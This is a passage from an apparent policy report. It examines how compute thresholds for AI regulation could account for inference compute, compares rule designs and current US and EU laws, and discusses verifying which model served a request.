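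Changing the length of the reference answer changes all three budgets by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. If a task took the reference model 100,000 tokens, that model would need a budget of 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the limit of 10^17 would be too low for all three models. Many of the hacking tasks described earlier take millions of tokens, though much of that is rereading, which takes little compute.

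Real models most clearly violate the assumption of compute-optimal training. OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, according to the Epoch AI estimate in Ruiloba Portilla's data. The formula gives about 200 billion parameters for that total, but the model uses only 5.1 billion per token, about 40 times fewer. If it needed the same number of tokens, it could require 40 times less inference compute than the formula suggests. The smaller gpt-oss model uses 3.6 billion parameters per token. The larger model took nine times as much training compute but uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token, whereas the formula gives a factor of three.

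### Why models with equal training compute can differ

Training compute is of some use to a regulator, since models with more of it generally score higher on the same token budget. But two models with the same training compute can need very different token budgets for the same task.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Emadi describes this as spending more on development in exchange for a model that may be cheaper to run, and notes that the student may not keep all the teacher's abilities. The student's training total puts it in the wrong place on the training axis whether or not it includes the teacher's training. Suppose a student trained with 10^24 FLOP learns from a teacher trained with 10^26. If the total covers only the student's own training, the student will probably do better than other models with that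 total and have a lower required budget. If the total also includes the teacher's training, it is slightly higher than the teacher's, though the student is likely to be weaker.

A developer can also use a lot of inference to produce good answers to hard problems, then train a new model of similar size to give such answers directly. If this works well, the new model needs much less inference for the same result. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on many runs of o1. The developer counts the inference used to produce the answers as training compute, but it may add more capability than the same amount of ordinary pre-training. Ruiloba Portilla found that cheaper inference and smaller models make this process easier, but could not tell from the data whether developers were repeating it from one model to the next.

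Better algorithms also shift the curve. *GATE* cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, two models trained with the same amount of compute but released two years apart would differ by a factor of about 3 to 6 in effective training compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If *r* is 2, the older model would need about 8 to 40 times as much inference compute to match the newer one, assuming both use the same compute per token.

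Developers can also choose different model sizes for the same training compute. Roberts and colleagues calculated that a developer who expects to sample the model repeatedly should train a much smaller model than the compute-optimal one, on far more text per parameter, because the smaller model gets more attempts from the same inference budget. This result is uncertain for large models, because they fitted their equations to 106 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and extrapolated to training runs of 10^25 FLOP. They also measured success by pass@k, which leaves out the work of identifying the right answer among the attempts. Developers do seem to be moving in this direction, perhaps simply because small models are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the compute-optimal size roughly halves every 15 months.

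The kind of training also matters. Emadi notes that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use long reasoning productively, so results from such a model do not show that another model would gain as much from longer answers. Reinforcement learning also has a different return on compute than pre-training. Ord wrote in October 2025 that xAI had used about 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4's post-training with little apparent improvement, although he called this evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to a related argument by Ord, saying that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that its efficiency has probably improved substantially since o1 and o3.

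*GATE* handles some of these differences by using effective compute in place of raw FLOP. This is a sensible simplification for an economic simulation, though it reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, according to its documentation. Effective compute is less useful for a regulator. A developer can report how many FLOP a training run used, but estimating the effective compute requires measuring how well the model performs, which is what the regulator hoped to predict from training compute.

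## Ways to write a threshold over model and budget

A rule can account for both the model and the budget by setting a lower training threshold for models that make good use of long reasoning, converting inference into an equivalent amount of training compute, scoring each run with a formula that includes both training and inference compute, or giving each class of model its own budget. Each option depends on an estimate of how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace, so uncertainty in that estimate affects them all.

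### A lower training threshold for reasoning models

The compromise that Ord suggested is the simplest to apply. It covers a model if either

- its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, or
- its developer used more than some smaller amount, such as 10^24 FLOP, for pre-training and then post-trained the model for high-inference use.

A regulator needs one number and one yes-or-no answer for each model. The rule classifies a model regardless of how much compute anyone uses on a particular task, because it treats the ability to use a large budget as a property of the model.

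With the lower threshold, the rule would cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but not gpt-oss-20b, which took about 5.5 × 10^23. Users can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort on both models.

The lower threshold would greatly widen the rule's coverage. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 FLOP, but just under 40 organisations had a model above 10^24. The number is presumably larger now.

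Ord himself worries that the second condition would add complexity and "blur the clear demarcation lines that make current frameworks effective". Developers can prepare a model for heavy inference in different ways, such as using reinforcement learning or, as Boizard and colleagues did, training it on examples of long reasoning from a stronger model. A user who samples a model thousands of times and checks the answers needs no special post-training, so the rule would miss heavy use of a 10^25 FLOP model that lacks it. If most new models have such training, the condition excludes very little, and the rule amounts to a single training threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

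Both thresholds also count only pre-training. A developer could pre-train a model with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, use far more on post-training, and stay outside the rule. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team would limit post-training separately, prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. It would also require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22.

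### Converting inference into training compute

Under the rule in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, heavy inference raises a model's training total. A regulator would

1. find the baseline, which is the inference compute that a compute-optimal model with the same training compute would use;
2. count the orders of magnitude by which actual inference compute per request exceeds that baseline;
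3. convert this excess into orders of magnitude of training compute; and
4. add the result to the model's training total and compare it with the legal threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos take their rates for converting inference compute into training compute from the 2023 Epoch AI study of the tradeoff between the two. For most tasks, 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of excess inference compute count as about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, and capability usually levels off after that. For mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude of excess inference compute count as 3 to 4 of training compute.

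In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of about 10^11 FLOP per request, but the developer uses 10^15. They describe the excess as 3 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute. This raises the total to 10^26 FLOP, above the European threshold of 10^25. The 2 is added to the exponent, which multiplies the training compute by 100. Adding the 10^15 FLOP itself to 10^24 would make no noticeable difference.

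The step from 10^11 to 10^15 is 4 orders of magnitude, not 3. The mistake doesn't change the answer, because they say gains on most tasks level off after about 3 orders, and 4 would still count as about 2. They use 10^14 in an earlier illustration of the same idea, for which 3 is correct.

### One token or one answer

The baseline of 10^11 FLOP is a more serious problem. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount per request, meaning all the compute used to answer one prompt. But they derive the baseline from compute per token, which grows with the size of the model. The compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP in the previous section uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP for one token, so their baseline for a whole request is roughly what that model uses for a single token.

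The Epoch AI study supports this reading. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate inference compute as 2 FLOP per parameter, the usual figure for one token. They put a "single inference" of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, about the compute for one token. They also estimate that 300 million people each sending one 1,000-token query a day would use 110 trillion forward passes (runs through the network) a year, or 1,000 passes per query.

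Forward passes are easy to confuse with answers because some of the evidence on exchange rates comes from board games. In Hex, one forward pass can choose a complete move, so one pass is one answer, but a language model needs a pass for every token it writes.

The mistake makes a large difference to the rule. An ordinary 500-token answer from the model in the example takes 500 times the baseline, an excess of 2.7 orders of magnitude. An excess of that size counts as about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, so this one answer would put the model at 10^26 FLOP, over the European threshold. Even a short paragraph of 100 tokens would be enough. Almost any conversation with a model trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP would cross the threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that hundreds of such models already existed.

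One ordinary answer is a better baseline, and it matches the cited evidence. The chart for a mathematics test compares numbers of complete samples, and taking ten times as many samples improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens, the baseline is about 10^14 FLOP, and the 10^15 FLOP in the example is only ten times that. If 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute is worth one order of magnitude more training compute, this tenfold increase is worth about 5 to 10 times the training compute. The total is then between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the European threshold, so the example no longer triggers the rule.

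Changing the baseline does not fix the rule for mixture-of-experts models. gpt-oss-120b uses about 40 times fewer FLOP per token than the compute-optimal formula gives, so a baseline of 1,000 tokens at the formula's rate would let it write about 40,000 tokens before any counted as excess. A regulator could use each model's actual FLOP per token instead, but the developer would have to disclose it.

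Pistillo and Villalobos note that heavy inference makes every use of a model more expensive, so developers may not find it a worthwhile way around the threshold. The expense would not deter someone who needs only a few very good answers. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect enforcement to be hard for mathematics and coding. A saving of 3 to 4 orders of magnitude in training compute means that a model trained with 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP could reach a threshold of 10^26, and regulators would have too many such models to monitor. They call their example "purely illustrative" and note that the exchange rate may differ between tasks.

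Another difficulty is deciding whose runs count. One customer's very long run could push a model over the threshold even if its developer never ran it that way. A regulator could instead apply the conversion to the largest budget a provider lets customers select, the figure Caparelli Piochi wants providers to declare. The rule would then classify models rather than runs. It would not work for open models, which people can run on their own chips for as long as they like.

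### A weighted sum of logarithms

The formula in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* combines the two kinds of compute in a single index:

*C*(OOM) = *a* × log *C*(tr) + *b* × log *C*(inf).

*C*(tr) is training compute, *C*(inf) is inference compute, and *a* and *b* are weights. A regulator would calculate the index for each run and apply the duty if it exceeds a fixed value. The researchers call this a "straightforward, albeit imperfect" way to approximate capability and give no values for the weights.

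Only the ratio of the weights affects which runs cross the threshold, since a regulator who doubled both could simply double the trigger. Ord supplied a ratio in the February 2025 version of his essay:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A weight of 0.7 means that ten times the inference counts the same as five times the training. For Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model run with 10,000 times its normal inference, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to the 27 he used. He warned against relying too heavily on such formulas, partly because the benefit of inference depends on the task.

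Other estimates give different weights. Ruiloba Portilla's reported exchange rate implies a weight of about 0.71, or 0.86 if recalculated from the token counts. *GATE*'s default is equivalent to a weight of 0.5, in a range from 0.25 to 1.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the gpt-oss models suggests a way to measure the weight directly. Each benchmark has four scores, for the small and large models at low and high reasoning effort. Dividing the gain from ten times the tokens by the gain from ten times the training compute gives an estimate of *b*/*a*. But the estimate depends on which model is used to measure the gain from tokens, and on SciCode that gain differed about fivefold between the two models. A regulator would still have to choose one weight for all models and tasks.

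The formula also has the wrong shape at the extremes. On a log-log plot, all runs with the same index value lie on a straight line. The paper's simulated equal-capability curves are roughly straight over the range shown, but real curves are L-shaped over a wider range. Under the formula, any model can reach any index value with enough inference, even if its performance plateaus. The paper's own theory allows for tasks that a model can never solve because it did not learn the necessary skills, which the index does not account for.

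A regulator would also need accurate figures for both kinds of compute. The researchers note that there is no agreed way to measure training compute, that companies do not necessarily track the exact amount for each model, and that a developer could attribute part of it to other models or say it was wasted. With a weight of 0.7 on inference, understating training compute by a factor of 10 lowers the index as much as understating inference compute by a factor of about 27.

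### A budget for each class of model

A regulator could sort models into classes and publish a per-task budget for each class instead of using a formula. The duty would apply when a task used more than the budget for the model's class. The practical advantages over a formula are that the regulator can set no limit for a class and can change one class's budget without affecting the others.

The illustrative table below uses the example from the previous section, in which the capability of concern is what a compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP achieves with 1,000 tokens. For simplicity, it sorts models into classes by training compute. How a regulator should assign the classes is a separate problem.

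| Class | Training compute (FLOP) | Budget per task (FLOP) | Tokens within the budget, for a model at the top of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to 10^24 | No limit | No limit |
| Middle | Above 10^24, up to 10^25 | 6 × 10^15 | About 10,000 |
| High | Above 10^25, up to 10^26 | 2 × 10^15 | About 1,000 |
| Top | Above 10^26 | 10^15 | About 170 (if trained with 10^27 FLOP) |

The middle and high budgets are the lowest estimates of the required budget for the strongest model in each class. This cautious choice produces many false alarms for the weaker models in the class. A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP is in the middle class, but its required budget is between 3 and about 500 times what the class allows, depending on the exchange rate. Narrower classes would reduce this error but add more boundaries to argue about. Developers would also have a reason to stop training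 just below a boundary, since staying under 10^25 FLOP, for example, triples the budget.

The low class has no limit because its models probably plateau below the capability of concern on most tasks. That assumption is less safe for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, such as hacking. At the most favourable rate Pistillo and Villalobos use for mathematics and coding, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could make up a thousandfold gap in training compute by using 100,000 times its normal inference compute, or about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. A more careful table would therefore set separate budgets for different kinds of task, and someone would have to classify each run.

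Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. He notes that the European AI Act would allow this but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, would not.

### Four cases under the four rules

The same four cases show how the rules differ. All the models are compute-optimal and post-trained for long reasoning, and the capability of concern is the same as in the class table. The tasks' answers are not easy to check.

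| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens written | Inference compute (FLOP) | Reaches the capability of concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, huge budget | 10^23 | 1 billion | 5.8 × 10^19 | No, it plateaus first |
| Mid-size model, large budget | 10^25 | 1 million | 5.8 × 10^17 | Yes |
| Frontier model, short answer | 10^27 | 1,000 | 5.8 × 10^15 | Yes |
| Task routed across the mid-size and small models | 10^25 and 10^23 | 2,000 and 10 million | 1.2 × 10^15 and 5.8 × 10^17 | Yes, but only together |

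In the routed case, the mid-size model does the one step that the small model could never do, and the small model does the rest. Neither model would reach the capability of concern on its own with the compute it uses.

The rules need some settings:

- The two-part rule uses Ord's thresholds of 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP.
- The conversion uses a baseline of 1,000 tokens and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Each order of magnitude of excess inference counts as 0.8 of training, the middle of the range for most tasks, up to a maximum of 2.
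- The weighted index uses weights of 1 and 0.7. Its trigger is 36.7, the value for a 10^26 FLOP model that writes 1,000 tokens.
- The class table is the one above.

All the rules count each model's compute separately.

| Case | Two-part rule | Conversion | Weighted index | Class table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, huge budget | Correct | Correct | False alarm | Correct |
| Mid-size model, large budget | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
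| Frontier model, short answer | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Routed task | Correct | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| **Total false alarms** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total misses** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-part rule does best, but the cases favour it because none involves harmless use of a strong model. If the mid-size model writes an ordinary 500-token answer, the two-part rule covers it and the other three do not. Ordinary answers probably far outnumber dangerous runs, so this matters a great deal if the duty applies to each run, but less if the duty is to test the model once. The two-part rule also depends on the mid-size model's post-training. Without that training, it would miss both the mid-size run and the routed task, even if the million tokens were used for repeated attempts that reached the capability of concern.

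The class table's results are also better than they would be in practice, because its budgets come from the same example as the cases. A regulator would not know the required budgets of real models as well.

The conversion correctly leaves the small model below the threshold only because it uses the rates for most tasks. Under the rates for mathematics and coding, the small model's excess of 6 orders of magnitude in inference compute counts as 4 orders of magnitude of training compute, which puts it at 10^27 FLOP and over the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos's original one-token baseline would cover the routed task, because its 2,000 tokens are 3.3 orders of magnitude above that baseline. But it would also cover nearly every reply of more than about 20 tokens from the mid-size model.

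The weighted index's results depend on the weight chosen. Any weight between about 0.40 and 0.67 classifies both the small and mid-size models correctly. At Ord's 0.7 the small model causes a false alarm, and at 0.25, the low end of the *GATE* range, the index misses the mid-size model. No positive weight prevents false alarms at every budget, because a large enough run by the small model will always cross the trigger. Capping the inference term would fix this. The index also covers any frontier-model answer longer than about 12 tokens, and an answer of that length can contain very little.

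The routed task is the hardest case for the three rules that measure budgets. All three would cover it if they counted the whole task's compute as the strongest model's. But then a billion harmless tokens from a small model would also trigger the duty if a mid-size model wrote a one-line summary at the end. Applying the rules this way would also require someone who can see the whole task. If the two models belong to different providers, each provider sees only its own part, and the user may be the only person who knows the total.

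## Classifying the model before setting its budget

To set a meaningful limit on inference compute, a regulator has to know which model is running and roughly how capable it is at different budgets. Current laws classify models mainly by training compute, and none of those covered here imposes a duty because a single task uses a lot of inference compute. Testing models at several inference budgets would classify them better, but the results would support conclusions only up to about the largest budget tested. Within a few years, providers could probably prove which model handled a task on their own servers, but this would not cover open-weight models that people run privately.

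### Why the model comes first

If a provider reports only that one task used 10^17 FLOP, a regulator cannot tell whether the run was dangerous, even if the figure is exact. In the earlier example with three models, that amount was far more than the strongest model needed and possibly far less than the weakest one needed.

A class table has few budgets, so the regulator only needs to know whether the model reaches the capability of concern at each of them, not the model's whole capability curve.

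### Ways to sort models

Training compute is the easiest basis for classifying a model because a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 53 shows why lawmakers value this. According to the copy in the AGORA database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it.

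In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, agree that a law needs a clear line, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers too uncertain. But they think training compute is a poor basis for that line, since it measures only one input. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the text. They also worry that developers will stop training at the threshold and release models with faults that more training would have fixed.

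Training compute also gives no budget by itself, and the exchange rates for converting it into one are very uncertain.

Capability tests measure what the regulator cares about. Testers would run the model on suitable tasks at several compute budgets and record the smallest one at which it reached the capability of concern. They would need to try several methods and good tools, and to test each kind of task separately. The main drawbacks are that the tests are expensive and cannot be run until the model exists.

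An authority can also designate a model, which means officially placing it in a class regardless of its training compute. This is useful when a small model is unexpectedly dangerous. But the authority first has to learn about the model, and it needs evidence for the decision, most likely from tests.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose combining several measures. They sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and full-scale frontier use, and assess each system on four axes:

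- capability, estimated from training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities;
- autonomy, on a scale from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment;
- the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, such as biological design or defence;
- its declared use and how safely it has behaved.

A system goes into the highest tier it reaches on any axis, so a developer cannot lower the tier of a powerful system by calling it educational. Training compute can be a reason to raise a system's tier, but not to place it in a low one. Toh and Jain would give the decision to an independent evaluation body, because legislators are slow and developers who classify their own systems lack outside checks.

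Assigning a system the highest tier that any axis indicates makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. If each of the four axes wrongly indicates a higher tier for 10% of the systems that belong in a low one, and the errors are independent, then 34% of those systems are placed too high. The tiers also determine who may use a system, not how much compute a task may use, and none of the axes measures inference compute. A regulator could still attach budgets to the tiers. One base model might then have different budgets in different products, because autonomy and field of use depend on the product.

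### How current law sorts models

The EU and three US states have adopted training-compute thresholds for advanced models.

| Law | Training compute above which it covers a model | Who has the heavier duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of models with systemic risk | August 2025 for these models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
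| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The European threshold is the most flexible. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that a developer whose model exceeds it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and that the European Commission may designate a model below it as posing such a risk. The Commission could therefore designate a small model if tests with a large inference budget showed dangerous abilities.

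The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details the Act's requirements for the most advanced models. According to Ord, it requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess models the Act already covers. He adds that regulators cannot judge a model's risk from how it performs without reasoning tokens if people could run it with far more compute.

The state laws are less flexible. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three define a frontier model by the same training threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Illinois and New York laws take effect on the same date. The California and Illinois laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a model trained with low-precision integer arithmetic can still meet the threshold.

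None of the four laws has a trigger based on inference compute. Ansari reached the same conclusion about the EU Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order and the UK's emerging code.

Some duties apply to running a model, however much compute it uses. Under SB 53, large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. A company that ran its best model with enormous compute budgets would have to consider this in its assessment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

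Whether the EU Act covers internal use is less clear. Ord reads the Act's training threshold as requiring oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo that found the Act applies to internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions. This matters because a developer can use much larger budgets internally than it sells to customers.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule that prohibits certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. A rule on inference could likewise set a lower budget for biology than for other work.

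California's yearly review could in principle lead to a different definition. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the law. A per-task trigger would do badly on the review's criteria, because a developer can't know before deployment how much compute each customer will use, and outsiders can't easily check the amount. A trigger based on the largest budget a provider offers would do better, since the provider chooses that figure and can publish it.

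### Fine-tuned and distilled versions

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, often on narrower material. SB 53 counts compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the model's training total. This prevents developers from lowering the total by splitting one run into several, but the total is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the required inference budget.

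For example, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold after 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning only improved its tone. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and then given 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would stay at about one-ninetieth of the threshold, even if this training cut its required budget by a factor of 100.

Responsibility is also unclear when one company modifies another's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that adapts a frontier model with a little extra training therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though the adapted model is above the threshold.

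Illinois lawmakers considered a clause that would have made the person who modified a model responsible for the new version, if that person met the definition, and relieved the original developer of responsibility. In May 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting the clause, and the version the Senate passed does not contain it.

New York's governor addressed the question only for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her statement that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party modified. This suggests that original developers may have to report some incidents involving versions of their models that others modified.

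Modifying a model can also invalidate its test results. Refusals can hide a model's ability, as they did in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of compute. If a regulator classifies an open-weight model while it still refuses dangerous requests, the class may be wrong for a modified copy. Testers should therefore use a version without refusals.

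Distilled models are harder to classify because the student's own training compute can be small. The original New York law included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Legislators removed this clause when they amended the law in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

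The clause would not have covered many students anyway. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip's peak rate. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably have cost less than $5 million.

Another option is to presume that a student model is in its teacher's class until tests show otherwise. This would be too strict for most small students, which plateau earlier than their teachers, but their developers could pay for tests to prove that. The rule would also depend on honest reporting, since someone who trains on another company's outputs may not disclose it.

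### A better agent framework after classification

A better agent framework, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, does not change the model's training compute. Laws that classify models by training compute would therefore not reclassify the model, even if its required budget fell. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. An agent framework made by another company probably does not count as a modification of the model.

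A regulator could allow for this by setting the budget well below the compute at which the model reaches the capability of concern in tests. If that is 10^17 FLOP, a budget of 10^16 leaves a tenfold margin. If new frameworks cut the required compute by a factor of 3 each year, which is only an assumption, the margin lasts about two years. A tenfold margin is not excessive, because a single search procedure in the tests by Wu and colleagues may have cut the required compute by a factor of seven. It also causes more false alarms until the frameworks improve.

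Toh and Jain's autonomy axis would directly account for some new frameworks. A framework that lets an agent work for long periods with authority over external actions raises the system's autonomy level, which can move it to a higher tier without a new capability test. A framework that only makes the agent's searches more efficient would not have this effect.

### Tasks split across several models

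Some services send parts of one task to different models, which may be in different classes. A regulator could add up the share of each model's budget that the task used:

*S* = sum over all models of *C*(*m*) / *L*(*m*).

Here *C*(*m*) is the compute the task used on model *m*, and *L*(*m*) is the budget for that model's class. The duty applies when *S* is greater than 1. Suppose two models each have a budget of 6 × 10^15 FLOP and each uses 4 × 10^15 on the task. Neither exceeds its own budget, but *S* is 1.33, so the duty applies.

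Adding up shares would not have caught the routed task in the previous section, because the mid-size model used a fifth of its budget and the small model's class had no limit, so *S* is only 0.2. The method works when similar models divide the work, but not when each contributes something the other lacks.

The alternative is to test and classify the whole service as one system. This would measure the combined capability, but the operator could change the models or the routing at any time. The class would therefore have to apply to a fixed list of models and routing rules, and a change to either would require a new test.

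Location is another problem. Ansari points out that a user in one country may send a request to a provider based in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third on chips designed in a fourth. Decentralised networks can split a single request among machines with different owners. No single authority may be able to see all the parts.

### Which budget to use for the test

The regulator needs to know a model's class to set its budget, but has to choose a budget to run the test that determines the class. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the test result can set the limit directly:

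1. Before training, assign the model a provisional class from its expected training compute.
2. After training, test it at that class's budget and then at larger ones, for instance in tenfold steps.
3. If it reaches the capability of concern, set the limit at or below the smallest budget at which it did so.
4. If it never does, set the limit at the largest budget tested.

Under the fourth rule, a failed test does not give a model an unlimited budget. A developer who wants customers to have a larger budget has to pay for a test at that budget. Similarly, Toh and Jain place a system one tier higher until its developer supplies any missing evidence. The EU's rebuttable presumption also puts the burden of proof on the developer.

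The tests need many runs. For a regulator to be 95% confident that a model has less than a 10% chance of completing a particular dangerous task at the limit, testers need 29 full-budget runs without a success, because a model with a 10% chance would fail all 29 only about 5% of the time.

For 50 tasks this comes to 1,450 runs. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking runs with 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, so the whole test would cost less than $87,000. If cost grew in proportion to the budget, a test at 500 million tokens would cost up to $870,000 and one at 50 billion tokens up to $87 million. Large developers could afford the first two tests, but the third would deter many of them. If the regulator cared only about the average success rate over all the tasks, far fewer runs would be enough.

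The result still depends on how well the testers use the budget. If they miss the best method, the limit will be too high, and no number of runs with a worse method will reveal the mistake. Testers would therefore have to repeat some of the tests as methods improved.

### Showing which model handled a task

A limit for each class also requires the authority to know, for each task, which model did the work, how many tokens it processed and how many FLOP each token took. The developer can disclose the FLOP per token once for each model, but the model and the number of tokens change from task to task.

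Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control deployed AI systems, based mostly on provider documentation from May 2026. These are the most relevant ones.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting for each request | How many tokens the model read and wrote | Deployable now |
| Separate accounting for cached and reasoning tokens | How much work the provider reused, and how much went into reasoning | Deployable now |
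| Signed tool calls and reasoning | That the provider's own system produced a step | Deployable now |
| Attestation from a secure enclave | Which model and code ran | 2 to 3 years |
| A certificate for each output | That a given input and set of weights produced it | 5 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | That a stated model produced an output, without revealing its weights | 5 to 10 years |
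| Energy use for each request | How much power the request took | Speculative |

"Deployable now" means that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, but it may not be secure enough for a regulator. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two, including signed tool calls.

Token accounting is the most useful of these today. Because providers count cached tokens separately, a regulator could exclude computation done for earlier tasks from a task's total. But the figures come from the provider, so their reliability depends on the provider's honesty.

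A secure enclave would reduce this dependence. It is a part of a chip that the rest of the computer cannot inspect or alter, and it issues a signed statement of what it is running. The authority could keep a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and check that the enclave reports the same one. Without this check, a provider could submit one version of a model for testing and serve another under the same name.

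Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already support this kind of protection. Ansari found that none of the four providers studied offered enclave-protected inference through its standard service, and attributed this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Zero-knowledge proofs would give stronger evidence, but they take far too much extra computation for the largest models.

Until attestation is available, an inspector could check a service by sending it questions. On Li's test of obscure facts, a tenfold difference in model size changed the score by about 16 percentage points. If a provider secretly used a model a tenth of the declared size, putting 200 questions to both the service and a reference copy of the declared model would probably reveal it, since 16 points is about three times the expected sampling error. The check would probably miss a model of the same size with different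 post-training, even though its required budget could be very different. A dishonest provider might also recognise the inspector's account and serve it the declared model.

Seventeen of Ansari's twenty methods are inadequate against a government that runs models on its own infrastructure. The other three, attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits, offer only partial protection. Attestation and signed tool calls are adequate against a deployer with moderate resources.

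Monitoring individual queries also raises privacy concerns. Ansari observes that it is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Enclaves could help by confirming which model ran without revealing the query, but no legal framework yet requires this form of attestation.

### Open-weight models on private chips

These methods do not work when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own chips. Nobody else counts the tokens or checks the weights, so Ansari's ratings cover only commercial services. For private use, Ansari relies instead on controls built into the chips. Decentralised networks are somewhat easier to monitor because the network can at least be identified.

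Controls on large computing facilities would be unlikely to detect such runs. An H100 chip working at 70% of its peak rate performs 10^17 FLOP in under two and a half minutes. The most favourable earlier estimate for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to match one trained with a thousand times more was 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take the same chip about two and a half hours. Large models need several chips to hold their weights, but a small business can rent them. Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as more companies can supply inference compute.

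Ord also thinks heavy inference makes open-weight models somewhat less worrying overall, because every user has to pay for the compute, but he makes an exception for misuse that takes only a few runs.

Private users can ignore a per-task limit on an open-weight model, so the limit can bind only the companies that host the model for others. For everyone else, the regulator has to act before release, based on how capable the model becomes at the largest inference budget a determined user could afford. Even if a dangerous capability requires a budget above the legal limit, the limit doesn't stop private users from reaching it.

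SB 53 does apply at that point, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model, but the law does not require tests at any particular inference budget. Toh and Jain would forbid public downloads of any system in their highest tier. They would leave the weights of low-tier systems open, because an altered copy could do only limited harm.

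## The case for one limit for every model, or for regulating models alone

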